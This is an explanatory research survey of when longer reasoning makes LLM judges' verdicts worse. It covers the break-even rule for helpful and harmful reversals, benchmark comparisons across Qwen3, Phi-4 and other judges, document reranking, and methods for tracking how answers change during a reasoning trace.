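# Overthinking in reasoning-based AI judges: when longer deliberation makes verdicts worse

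## What a reasoning judge does and what counts as overthinking

In artificial intelligence research, a judge is a language model that assesses the output of another language model. Many judges now write out their reasoning, sometimes at a length of thousands of words, before they give a verdict. The added reasoning usually makes verdicts more accurate, most clearly in mathematics and programming. But it sometimes leads a judge to pick the wrong answer when it would have picked the right one immediately. This is usually called overthinking, a term that comes from work on models that solve problems rather than grade answers.

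Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges rank models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases), choose the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward signal during training, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues describe in *JudgeBench* (2024). They also take over some supervision of models whose work people cannot easily check. Tan and colleagues point out that crowd workers short of time struggle to verify a proof or code, and may favour the longer or more plausible-sounding answer.

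A judge's mistakes probably matter most in training, because the trained model learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind systems such as ChatGPT, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic reward model in detail. This model is scalar, meaning that it reads an answer and outputs one number. If two answers score s₁ and s₂, the model estimates the chance that people prefer the first as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). A generative reward model, which is a judge used in training, instead writes a judgment in text, usually with reasoning, before its verdict.

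Judging comes in three formats. In pairwise choice, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better one. In right-or-wrong marking, it reads a single answer and decides whether it is correct. In *SLMJury*, for example, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave their judges a question, a reference solution and a student model's worked answer, and asked for "correct" or "incorrect". A judge can err by calling a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance). In scoring, the judge rates an answer, for instance from 1 to 5. Few answers have one true score, so researchers check whether the judge ranks answers in the same order as human raters or a stronger model. Harm is therefore harder to identify in scoring, because a score can move slightly closer to the human one or further from it without becoming plainly right or wrong.

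### One judgment, with and without reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared judges built on Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with their reasoning mode on or off. Both modes received almost the same prompt, which told the judge to weigh accuracy, relevance, depth and several other qualities, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a letter giving its verdict. The only difference was that one prompt asked for "an explanation" and the other for "a short explanation". The "non-reasoning" judge therefore still writes a few sentences, but without a long reasoning trace beforehand.

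In one of their cases, the problem is to find how many times 7 divides 50 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is eight. Answer B missed the extra factor, but the judge without reasoning chose it for its fuller explanations. With reasoning on, the judge did the count itself, found B's mistake and correctly chose A.

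In another case, a multiple-choice question about a clinical examination, it was the short-form judge that correctly preferred the answer that settled on option D. The reasoning judge treated the question as mainly about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, which it took as pointing to option I. It also faulted the correct answer for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose the wrong answer as "more comprehensive and accurate". Zhang and colleagues see a pattern in such failures, in which the reasoning widens the scope of the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations.

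Another pair of answers explained why Mars looks red, one by iron oxide and the other by copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide answer in both modes, so the long reasoning trace did not improve the verdict.

These examples are only illustrations. Zhang and colleagues sampled the judges' text with some randomness, so two runs on the same case can disagree by chance, and only a large set of cases can show whether reasoning made the difference. The comparison also needs an initial verdict, meaning the verdict a judge gives, or would give if made to answer, before it reasons. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge a second time with reasoning off. Laddha and colleagues allowed the judge only 10 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for this verdict, against 8,192 for the reasoned one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a judge to give A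 or B as its first token, so the probabilities of the two letters also show how strongly it favors one answer. Three of the sixteen judges that Laddha and colleagues tested gave no initial verdict, because they always reason first and used up the 10 tokens before reaching one.

### Overthinking, inefficiency and reversals

The literature uses "overthinking" for two different things. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, applies the term both to redundant reasoning, such as a trace hundreds of times longer than a trivial sum needs, and to reasoning so long that accuracy drops. The Mars verdict was inefficient because it used more reasoning than it needed, but it was still correct. Overthinking in the narrower sense is added reasoning that lowers a judge's accuracy on the same cases, and shortening the trace doesn't fix it if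 the verdicts stay the same.

Accuracy is measured over a set of cases, so describing a single case requires other terms. A harmful reversal is a correct initial verdict that becomes wrong after reasoning, like the one on the clinical question. A helpful reversal is a wrong initial verdict that becomes correct, like the one on 50 factorial. "Correct" here describes the verdict, not the answer under review, so a judge that first rejects a bad answer and then accepts it after reasoning has made a harmful reversal, which produces a false acceptance. A judge can make many harmful reversals without overthinking overall, as long as it makes more helpful ones.

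*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar classification for models that revise their own answers. It sorted cases into four groups by whether the answer was right before and after revision. Only two of the groups affect accuracy, right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. Judging is simpler than answering in one respect. A judge choosing between A and B can only correct a wrong verdict by changing it, whereas a model that changes a wrong answer may give another wrong answer.

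### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the judge's initial accuracy. Let *r* be the share of its wrong initial verdicts that reasoning corrects, and *d* the share of its right ones that reasoning spoils. A fraction 1 − *a* of all cases starts out wrong, so helpful reversals add (1 − *a*)*r* to accuracy. A fraction *a* starts out right, so harmful reversals subtract *ad*. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*

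Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting rather than a theory of how models behave. It holds for any set of cases in which both outcomes were recorded and scored by the same rule. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point. Reasoning improves accuracy only if *r*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), that is, only if initial accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *d*).

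Suppose that reasoning corrects 45% of a judge's wrong verdicts (*r* = 0.45) and turns 7.5% of its right verdicts wrong (*d* = 0.075). The first rate is six times the second. The table applies both rates to 4,000 cases at two levels of initial accuracy.

| | Initial accuracy 80% | Initial accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 3,200 | 3,800 |
| Harmful reversals | 240 | 285 |
| Wrong at first | 800 | 200 |
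| Helpful reversals | 360 | 90 |
| Right after reasoning | 3,320 (83%) | 3,605 (about 90%) |

With the same reasoning, this judge gains accuracy if its initial accuracy is below 0.45/0.525, or about 86%, and loses accuracy if it starts above that. At 95%, it has so few wrong verdicts to correct that even fixing all 200 would have left it 85 verdicts worse off. According to Reitich, a judge that starts at 95% cannot make up for spoiling more than about one in nineteen (5.3%) of its right verdicts, whatever its correction rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that the effect is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already get most questions right.

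The left-hand column shows how averages can mislead. Accuracy rose from 80% to 83% even though reasoning spoiled 240 verdicts. The same rise could come from 120 helpful reversals and no harmful ones, or from 800 helpful and 680 harmful. Reitich applies this analysis to a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 correct to 183. GPT-4 could have spoiled as few as 8 right answers, if it corrected none of its nine wrong ones, or as many as 17, if it corrected all nine. Measuring how often reasoning harms a judge therefore requires paired records for each case, but many papers report only the totals.

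The other implication is that one judge can gain on a hard set of cases and lose on an easy one. Results for models revising their own answers fit this pattern. On grade-school maths problems, Yang and colleagues found that a second attempt raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost ground even though it spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers, against 8.3% for Llama. If GPT-4 Turbo had kept its two rates but started from Llama's accuracy, the formula predicts it would have gained almost 5 points. Llama would have lost about as much if it had started from GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy.

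That swap assumes that the rates stay the same when the cases change, and there is no reason to expect that. A right verdict may well be hard to dislodge on an easy case. If so, *d* falls as *a* rises, and the loss shrinks or disappears. Reitich treats the two rates as measurements of a particular procedure on a particular population, and found that rates pooled over mixed arithmetic problems could predict badly once the mix of problems changed. An evaluator can use the rule to decide what to measure, but cannot predict from the rule alone that reasoning will hurt on the next easy test set.

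*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if *r* and *d* stay constant over repeated rounds of revision, accuracy converges on the break-even point, *r*/(*r* + *d*). Accuracy therefore rises if a model starts below that point and falls if it starts above. The predicted curves fitted five rounds of revision well. These results do not show whether anything similar happens within one long chain of reasoning, which is how most reasoning judges work.

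### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on reasoning judges comes from three sets of pairwise cases that differ widely in how much room they leave for correction. RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a human-verified pair of better and worse answers. A reward model gets a case right by scoring the better answer higher. RewardBench has become fairly easy, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues report in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that models score about 20 points lower on this successor.

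*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses wrong answers that differ from the right ones by subtle errors, and presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A case is "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so the label refers to misleading presentation and is a poor guide to how difficult the underlying question is.

JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, consists of 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one objectively correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. It gets credit for choosing the correct answer both times, or for choosing it once and declaring a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as errors. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero, and one that tossed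 a coin each time would score about 25%, so a score below 50% can still be better than chance.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the judge that Wu and colleagues trained scored 87.5% on RewardBench, 80.3% on RM-Bench and 65.1% on JudgeBench when it gave instant one-letter verdicts. By the break-even rule, reasoning has to be roughly seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one on RewardBench, four times as likely on RM-Bench, and not quite twice as likely on JudgeBench. The judge's reasoning exceeded the required ratio on all three benchmarks.

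### Long traces and wrong verdicts

Long reasoning traces often end in errors. In tests of models solving mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct traces were shorter on average than incorrect ones. But without the initial verdict, this pattern doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, because hard cases produce both long traces and wrong verdicts.

A hypothetical judge spends 300 tokens on each of 100 easy cases and gets 95 right, then spends 3,000 tokens on each of 100 hard cases and gets 70 right. Without reasoning, it would have got only 60 of the hard cases right. The judge makes 30 errors with long traces and 5 with short ones, even though reasoning reduced its errors on the hard cases from 40 to 30.

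Comparing traces on questions of similar difficulty partly separates the effect of length from that of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) split maths questions into three groups by how often a model solved them. Reasoning was up to 2.9 times as long in the harder groups, but within every group, correct answers typically had shorter reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each trace with the usual length of correct traces for the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions or on those the model could hardly ever solve. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the usual length and declined on either side.

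All of this concerns solving rather than judging, and even comparing responses to the same question does not show that length causes errors. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is trying to correct it. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) likewise suggests that longer responses might reflect a model's recognition that a question is difficult, or might themselves introduce mistakes. Observed lengths alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to change the amount of reasoning on the same cases, most directly by switching it off.

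## The same judge with and without reasoning

Several groups have run judges on the same cases with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually helped when a judge had to choose between two answers, by about 10 points in one study of small models. The results conflict mainly on maths. Laddha and colleagues found that most judges marked maths answers more accurately without reasoning, whereas two studies of Qwen3 judges found large gains from reasoning in maths and coding. The most likely explanation is that the judges in Laddha and colleagues' experiments were given the correct answer, while the Qwen3 judges had to work it out.

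### Marking answers against a reference

Laddha and colleagues tested sixteen judges from four families of open models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4), none larger than 14 billion parameters. The questions came from eight public test sets. Three contain math problems, which are grade-school word problems (GSM8K), altered versions of those problems (GSM-Plus) and competition problems (MATH). Two contain multiple-choice science questions. The researchers group the remaining three as "general reasoning". In these, a model must pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), work out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) or avoid popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

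Two student models answered all 32,412 questions, so each judge had 64,824 answers to mark in each setting. The stronger student averaged 82% correct and the weaker one 63%. Each answer came with a reference, which was a worked solution for maths problems that had one and otherwise just the correct answer. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the student's final answer with the reference.

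In the quick setting, the judge had to reply with one word, using at most 10 tokens. In the reasoned setting, it explained its judgment first and could use up to 8,192 tokens. Thirteen of the sixteen judges could work in both settings. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over the three maths sets and the three general sets. The judges appear in order of their quick accuracy on maths.

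| Judge | Maths, quick | Maths, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | 86.0 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
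| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | 91.9 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 | 89.2 | 62.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 63.3 |

Quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones on maths for 8 of the 13 judges, mostly by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Reasoned verdicts were more accurate on the general sets, also for 8 of the 13. Qwen2.5-3B lost the most on maths when it reasoned, falling from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus and from 91.3% to 79.5% on MATH. It gave a readable verdict at least 99.8% of the time in both settings, so garbled output was not the reason. On the general sets, the two largest gains with reasoning were Qwen2.5-7B's on TruthfulQA, from 56.4% to 80.3%, and Qwen3-4B's on WinoGrande, from 71.4% to 94.6%.

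Laddha and colleagues conclude that the effect of reasoning depends on the kind of task, not on the judge's capability. Checking a maths answer only involves matching a number or symbol, so further deliberation helps little, while common-sense questions are harder to settle in ten tokens. As evidence, they note that reasoning can make the same judge worse on one kind of task and better on the other.

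Fewer judges fit that pattern than the two 8-of-13 counts might suggest. Only four of the thirteen lost accuracy on maths and gained it on the general sets. Four gained on both, and four lost on both, although Qwen3-8B lost only 0.03 points on the general sets. The remaining judge, Llama 3.2 3B, gained on maths and lost on the general sets.

The judges' starting accuracy better separates the gains from the losses on maths. All eight judges that lost accuracy started above 94%, and all five that gained started below 90%. On the general sets, all six judges that started below 76% gained, but only two of the seven that started near 80% or higher did. This fits the break-even rule, and so do Qwen2.5-7B's results. It lost accuracy on maths, where it started at 95.9%, and gained on the general sets, where it started at 58.7%. Some of the pattern is simple arithmetic, since a judge that starts at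 38% has more room to rise than to fall. Still, the results don't show that the type of task alone determines whether reasoning helps.

The WinoGrande gain is also weaker evidence than it looks. Laddha and colleagues attribute it to resolving a pronoun step by step, but the judge already had the correct option and only needed to compare it with the student's choice. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% on this test set and the 8B and 14B versions both exceeded 93%, so Qwen3-4B's 71.4% looks peculiar to that model. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with reasoning, falling from 91.6% to 75.5%.

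Some of the labels may also be wrong. On HellaSwag, the best judges all scored within half a point of 79.5%, with or without reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. But a judge with the reference answer only has to compare two letters, and it would be odd for so many judges to fail at that equally often. Some of the shared "errors" might come from ambiguous student answers or from the marking program, which Laddha and colleagues acknowledge can misread a small fraction of answers.

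The two settings only partly isolate the effect of reasoning. Their prompts are closely matched, and both instructed the judge to consider only the final answer and ignore the student's steps. But the five Qwen3 judges sampled with some randomness in the reasoned setting and none in the quick one. The other eight judges had no randomness in either setting, and five of them still lost accuracy on maths, so sampling cannot be the whole cause. For those eight, however, "reasoning" meant an ordinary written explanation, not the long trace of a model trained to reason.

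Laddha and colleagues tested no budget between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so the losses might begin with the first sentence of explanation or only after thousands of tokens. They propose testing budgets such as 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens next. In their error analysis, they attribute Qwen2.5-3B's losses on maths to a tendency to follow the student's plausible but wrong steps, which could happen at almost any length.

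### Choosing between two answers without a reference

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench with their reasoning mode on and off. In the main comparison, the judges saw the question and two answers but no reference. The prompt had the same content in both modes, and every pair appeared in both orders. Reasoning added between 10 and 11 points at each size, averaged over RewardBench's four categories, and no category got worse at any size.

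The gains varied widely by category. In the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and coding, the 4B judge rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. In Chat Hard, where the better answer is difficult to identify, it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. In ordinary chat, it was already at 95.1% and gained one point. In Safety, where the judge often has to decide whether a model was right to refuse a request, the 4B judge gained 3.5 points and the two smaller judges each gained less than half a point.

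Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the judges without using reasoning. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised the 4B judge's average by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation of the plain prompt, whereas reasoning used only 1.8 times as much. On safety, though, a written rubric worked better than reasoning, because a judge cannot easily deduce a policy it hasn't been given. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised refusals of harmless requests. With it, the 4B judge scored 95.3% without reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric.

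Zhang and colleagues found a similar division between domains with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. They compared long reasoning traces with short explanations on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Long reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where it also gave the largest gains per extra token. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made results worse. Knowledge questions make up half of the JudgeBench pairs in the study, so a benchmark with a different mix would make the same judge's reasoning look more or less useful on average.

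Overall, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B judge. The smallest judge used about 19 times as many tokens with reasoning on, and the other two used about six times as many. (The ratios in the RewardBench study are lower because they measure total computation, including reading the prompt.) Zhang and colleagues also observed that choosing the right mode for each case helps larger judges less, since they make fewer mistakes without reasoning.

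The paper concludes from cases such as those about 50 factorial, Mars and the clinical examination that reasoning helps when a judgment requires explicit checking, is redundant when the better answer is obvious, and can do harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations. This plausibly explains why maths and coding gained most. But the paper gives only one worked case for each situation, so it does not establish how many of the losses on safety and knowledge came from irrelevant considerations.

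### Why the results on mathematics conflict

Qwen3-4B was tested in all three studies, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results conflict. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on maths from 96.6% to 94.1% when Laddha and colleagues gave it a reference, but raised its accuracy by 19 points when Jayarao and colleagues gave it maths and coding pairs without one.

When the judge has a reference, it has to find the final answer in the student's text and check whether it matches. A capable small model can nearly always do this correctly in one word, so reasoning can correct few mistakes and may cause new ones in several ways. For example, the judge might solve the problem again, make an error, and trust its own result over the reference. Without a reference, the judge has to do the maths itself, and it can do very little if it answers immediately. It may then judge by appearance, as the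 short-form judge did when it preferred the fuller but wrong explanation of 50 factorial.

When the judges had a reference answer, the losses from reasoning were concentrated in GSM-Plus. Reasoning lowered Phi-4's score by 6.7 points on that test set but by less than one point on GSM8K and on MATH, and the pattern was much the same for Qwen3-4B. GSM-Plus problems are deliberate alterations of familiar ones, and a judge that solves them again may be more likely to make a mistake. It is also possible that the references for some altered problems are wrong, in which case a judge that correctly flagged such an error would lose a point. Laddha and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

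Jayarao and colleagues found some direct evidence that a reference answer can partly substitute for reasoning. They gave the non-reasoning judges reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. On maths and coding, this raised the 4B judge from 77.1% to 85.7% and the 1.7B judge from 65.8% to 74.4%, a little under half the gain from reasoning. The 0.6B judge did not benefit. Model-written references can be wrong, so verified ones might have helped more.

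They did not test the reasoning mode with a reference, so they could not show whether reasoning becomes harmful once the answer is known. The explanation therefore rests on comparing studies that also used different problems and different tasks, with one set of judges marking single answers and the other choosing between two. A better test would give one judge the same maths answers with and without a reference, in both modes. Until then, quick verdicts seem a sensible default for marking maths against a trusted answer key, at least for judges that already do this well. The same results give no reason to switch reasoning off when there is no key.

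### Ranking documents and scoring against rubrics

The clearest reports of harm come from a neighbouring field, document reranking. Search engines often retrieve candidate documents with a fast method and then use a slower model, called a reranker, to order them by relevance. A pointwise reranker scores one document at a time, while a listwise reranker orders several together. A reranker resembles a judge that gives scores, but it assesses documents instead of a model's answers.

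Early results favoured reasoning. *Rank1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning reranker scored 18.7 on a set of difficult programming searches, while RankLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter reranker, scored 7.7. A perfect ordering would score 100. But these were different models, so something other than reasoning could have caused the gap.

*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) more closely compares three rerankers: one that scores documents directly, one that reasons first, and the second with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning consistently lowered accuracy, and did more harm in larger models. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes it harder for the reranker to account for partial relevance. A pointwise reranker's score is typically the probability it assigns to "relevant". Once it has reasoned to a definite conclusion, that probability is likely to be close to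 0 or 1, so a passable document and an excellent one get nearly the same score. Sampling several lines of reasoning and combining their results did not make up for the lost accuracy.

*The Overthinking Predicament* covers pointwise and listwise rerankers, under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Rerankers that reasoned first did worse than those that answered directly, both on ordinary searches and on searches chosen to require reasoning. In the pointwise case, reasoning made the models more likely to call a document relevant, whether or not it was. This is a problem when most candidates are irrelevant. Suppose 5 documents out of 100 are relevant. If reasoning raises the share of documents the reranker accepts from 80% to 100% for relevant ones and from 10% to 20% for irrelevant ones, it accepts one more relevant document and nine or ten more irrelevant ones.

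Reasoning also made listwise rerankers fit their training data better without improving their test results. The evidence on listwise reranking is less settled, because *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes explicit reasoning as generally successful there and treats the pointwise failures as the result that needs explaining.

These findings probably matter most for judges whose scores are used to rank many answers. Picking the best of fifty answers requires scores that differ, but a judge that only chooses between A and B can be certain every time without harm, because a confidence of 0.7 leads to the same verdict as 0.95.

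For judges that rate answers directly, the results depend on whose ratings count as correct. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model that was trained further and always reasons. On 80 conversations rated by two much larger models, the reasoning version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the larger models' scores, against 0.21 for plain Phi-4 (1 would be perfect agreement). On 1,600 summaries rated by human experts, the reasoning version did slightly worse, at 0.48 against 0.52. The two versions differ in training as well as in reasoning, and the reasoning version may rate more like other large language models.

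*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests more recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at two levels of reasoning effort. The judges applied single rubric criteria to essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts, 5,003 judgments in all, and were scored against human labels. Each judge ran first at its provider's default effort and then at high effort, with the same texts and the answer options in the same order. High effort multiplied the reasoning tokens by 1.8 for Luna and by 3 for Gemini. DeepSeek's rose by only about a sixth, which suggests that its default was already close to high.

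The extra effort didn't change the study's main conclusions about how the reasoning judges compare with "decision models", which output a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. At default effort, a decision model called Jev differed significantly in accuracy from the reasoning judges in 8 of 27 comparisons. It was more accurate in four of those and less accurate in the other four. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the reasoning judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

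This comparison did not test one model with and without reasoning, since Jev is a different system and the other judges reasoned at both effort levels. An individual judge may also have become slightly better or worse at high effort without changing the overall comparison. But the shared errors suggest why more thinking might not help here. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three reasoning judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could cause this. If so, these judges, like the safety judges without a rubric, were missing the standard they were meant to apply, and more reasoning would not supply it.

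### The reversals behind the averages

Most of these results are averages, which don't separate helpful reversals from harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues' 8B judge went from 82.2% to 87.9%, reasoning might have spoiled no right verdicts, or it might have spoiled right verdicts on as many as 12% of all cases and corrected nearly every wrong one. A large loss is more informative: Qwen2.5-3B fell by 10.5 points on GSM-Plus from 96.0%, so harmful reversals must have affected between 10.5% and 14.5% of the answers.

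Jayarao and colleagues are an exception, because they recorded which cases each mode got right. The table converts their figures for the 4B judge into the rates used in the break-even rule. It treats the verdict without reasoning as the initial verdict. The rates in the Reasoning row are approximate, because the figures for that category imply a higher initial accuracy than the 77.1% the paper gives elsewhere.

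| RewardBench category | Right at first | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 1.9% | 56% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.2% | 6.6% | 57% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 3.2% | 39% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (maths and coding) | 81.6% | 2.1% | 90% | 96.4% |

Helpful reversals outnumbered harmful ones in every category. Reasoning corrected about the same share of wrong verdicts in Chat and Chat Hard, but accuracy rose by almost 19 points in Chat Hard and by less than one in Chat, where the judge had few wrong verdicts to correct. At these rates, reasoning would have lowered accuracy in Chat if the judge had started above about 97%. Reasoning also reversed about one in fifteen right verdicts in Chat Hard, the highest rate of harm in any category, which the large average gain hides. The rate of harm was lowest in the category with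 the highest initial accuracy, as one would expect if right verdicts are harder to reverse on easy cases.

Some of these reversals would have happened even without a change of mode, because Jayarao and colleagues sampled the judge's output with some randomness in both modes. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this kind of instability by sending identical requests twice, in a version of their task where the judge reads a whole rubric at once. Between 7% and 14% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Two runs in the same mode have the same expected accuracy, so chance should add about as many harmful reversals as helpful ones. This raises both reversal rates but leaves the average gain roughly unchanged. Chance could account for most of the reversals in ordinary chat, where the two modes disagreed on only 4.5% of cases.

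## How verdicts change while a judge reasons

Running a judge with and without reasoning shows its initial and final verdicts, but not how it got from one to the other. The judge might settle on a verdict in its first few sentences and spend the rest of the trace justifying it, or it might reach the right verdict halfway through and then abandon it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer, but the studies that do this have tested models solving problems, not judges. For judges, the evidence is mostly counts of how many verdicts change when someone turns reasoning on, challenges the judge or runs it again.

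### Forcing answers from partial traces

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the following procedure:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and save the trace.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Give the model the question and only the first sentence of its reasoning, followed by the marker that ends its thinking and the opening words of an answer. Record the answer it gives.
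4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.
5. Force one more answer with no reasoning at all.

For a judge, the last step would give the initial verdict. Suppose a judge comparing two answers starts with A and then, sentence by sentence, gives A, B, A, A, B, B, B. Its verdict changes three times, but the first change to B lasts for only one sentence. Datta and colleagues treat such brief changes as noise, so they also report smoothed results, which count a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row. After smoothing, this judge changed its verdict once, from A to B. If A was correct, that was a harmful reversal, and the sequence shows roughly where in the reasoning it happened.

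To measure how a verdict changes during reasoning, an experimenter has to cut the trace before the judge states its conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which does study judges, explains that the judge states its conclusion in the reasoning before it writes the verdict, and the verdict merely copies it. For this reason, it doesn't work to check only at the end of the trace how much probability the judge gives to the verdicts it didn't choose, though that would take less compute.

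Forced answers can mislead too. A model interrupted early may only be guessing, and switching guesses isn't the same as abandoning a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), another study of problem solving, labels a trace as overthinking if the forced answer was correct at some checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens and the final answer was wrong. That is reasonable for a maths problem, where a model is unlikely to guess the right number, but it would work badly for a judge with only two possible verdicts. Any such judge that changes its mind and ends up wrong must have been right at some point, even if it was only guessing. A study of judges should therefore start from the initial verdict, or count only verdicts that persist.

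### When answers settle

Datta and colleagues tested several open models on multiple-choice questions, maths problems with numeric answers, writing search queries, and choosing which software tool to use. Averaged over these tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change. The average covers very different behavior, as the figures for the same model show:

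| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per trace | Changes per trace, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric maths | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The model nearly always picked its tool before it began to reason. On maths, it changed its answer at least once in about four out of five cases, or about three in four after smoothing. "Decide early" therefore doesn't describe its maths solving well, though about half of its reasoning still came after the last change that lasted. On harder tests, including graduate-level science questions, the models still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning tokens after the final change.

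Reasoning after the last change of answer is inefficient but doesn't affect the verdict. Datta and colleagues did not sort the changes into helpful and harmful ones. Their figures still limit how many answers could have been harmfully reversed, because an answer that never changed wasn't reversed. On multiple choice, at most 41% of Qwen3-4B's answers could have been reversed, for better or worse.

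It is unclear which row a judge would resemble. Choosing between A and B looks like multiple choice, but a judge that marks maths without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself, so its verdict might settle as late as a numeric answer does.

In other work on problem solving, answers also often settle early, but not at a predictable point. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models typically commit to an answer long before their reasoning ends. Yet cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length reduced accuracy more than cutting each one where a classifier detected commitment. The survey *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes stopping rules in general as checks of this kind, made on each trace while it is being generated. However, *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) found that, in the ordinary language models it tested, the probability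 of an answer partway through the reasoning only weakly predicted whether the model would end up correct, until late in the trace.

### Correct answers that models abandon

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked directly for correct answers that turn wrong. Their main test used 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They set the thinking budget at 32 levels between 500 and 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget they forced an answer.

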